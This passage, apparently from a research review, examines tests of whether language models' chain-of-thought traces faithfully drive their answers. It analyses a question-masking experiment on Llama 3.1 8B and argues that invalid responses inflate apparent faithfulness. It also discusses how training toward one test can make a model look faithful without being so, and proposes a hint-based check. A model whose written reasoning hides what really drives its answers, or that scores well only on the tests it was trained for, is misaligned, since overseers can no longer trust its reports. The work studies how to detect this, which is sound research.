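Wang and colleagues also tried deleting the question completely before the answer, which should make the model depend even more on the written trace. On ARC Easy, the share of answers that changed when dots replaced the trace fell from 63.6% to 37.4%, and the early-answering score fell from 0.281 to 0.066. They attribute these drops to the loss of the internal values formed alongside the question. Whatever the cause, the drops are hard to reconcile with treating the two tests as simple measures of reliance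 on the text.

Their experiment with partial masks raises another doubt. On StrategyQA, where the answer is true or false, they hid different shares of the question from Llama 3.1 8B's answer tokens:

| Question hidden (%) | Accuracy (%) | Answers changed by dots (%) | Early-answering AOC | Answers changed by a counterfactual trace (%) | Answers changed by a counterfactual question (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
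| 0 | 71.8 | 32.6 | 0.222 | 99.2 | 22.6 |
| 50 | 74.4 | 85.2 | 0.496 | 91.8 | 29.4 |
| 80 | 76.6 | 93.0 | 0.679 | 83.4 | 48.0 |
| 100 | 71.4 | 95.0 | 0.739 | 74.6 | 65.0 |

A faithful model should have high figures in every column except accuracy, which doesn't measure faithfulness, and the last column, where the question changes but the trace doesn't. As the mask grew, the model looked more faithful on the two removal tests and less faithful on the two counterfactual tests.

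The highest removal scores are also too high for a true-or-false task. A model that guessed after losing its trace would change its answer about half the time, not 95% of the time. For the same reason, a model that guessed until it saw the last sentence of its trace would have an AOC of at most about 0.5. The most likely explanation is that many of the new responses were neither "true" nor "false", much like the wrongly formatted answers that Baherwani and colleagues found with filler. If so, part of the apparent gain in faithfulness comes from invalid answers.

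### Evidence of a real gain

After training a model towards one test, developers need to measure it with a different kind of test. LIFT partly passes this check because it also raised the truncation scores. The training part of CASE does less well because it hardly changed the filler and early-answering scores. It did improve the counterfactual measures, but the same model wrote both their altered traces and the training data.

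The tester should also count invalid answers separately and rerun the unedited trace several times. Otherwise, a model that has become erratic will appear to depend more on its trace, because its answers change even when the trace is not edited. The tester should check ordinary accuracy too, but this is not enough, because a model might solve intact problems as well as before and still have lost the ability to notice a planted error.

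The most persuasive evidence would come from a case where the cause of the answer is known and did not appear in training. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* includes such an experiment. The researchers trained a model on mathematics problems without hints, using methods that discourage it from bypassing its trace, and then added wrong hints to the test problems. They report that the measures of reliance on the trace improved, and that in some settings the model also followed the wrong hints less often. A fuller test would check whether, in the cases where the model still followed a hint, its trace mentioned the hint more often than before.
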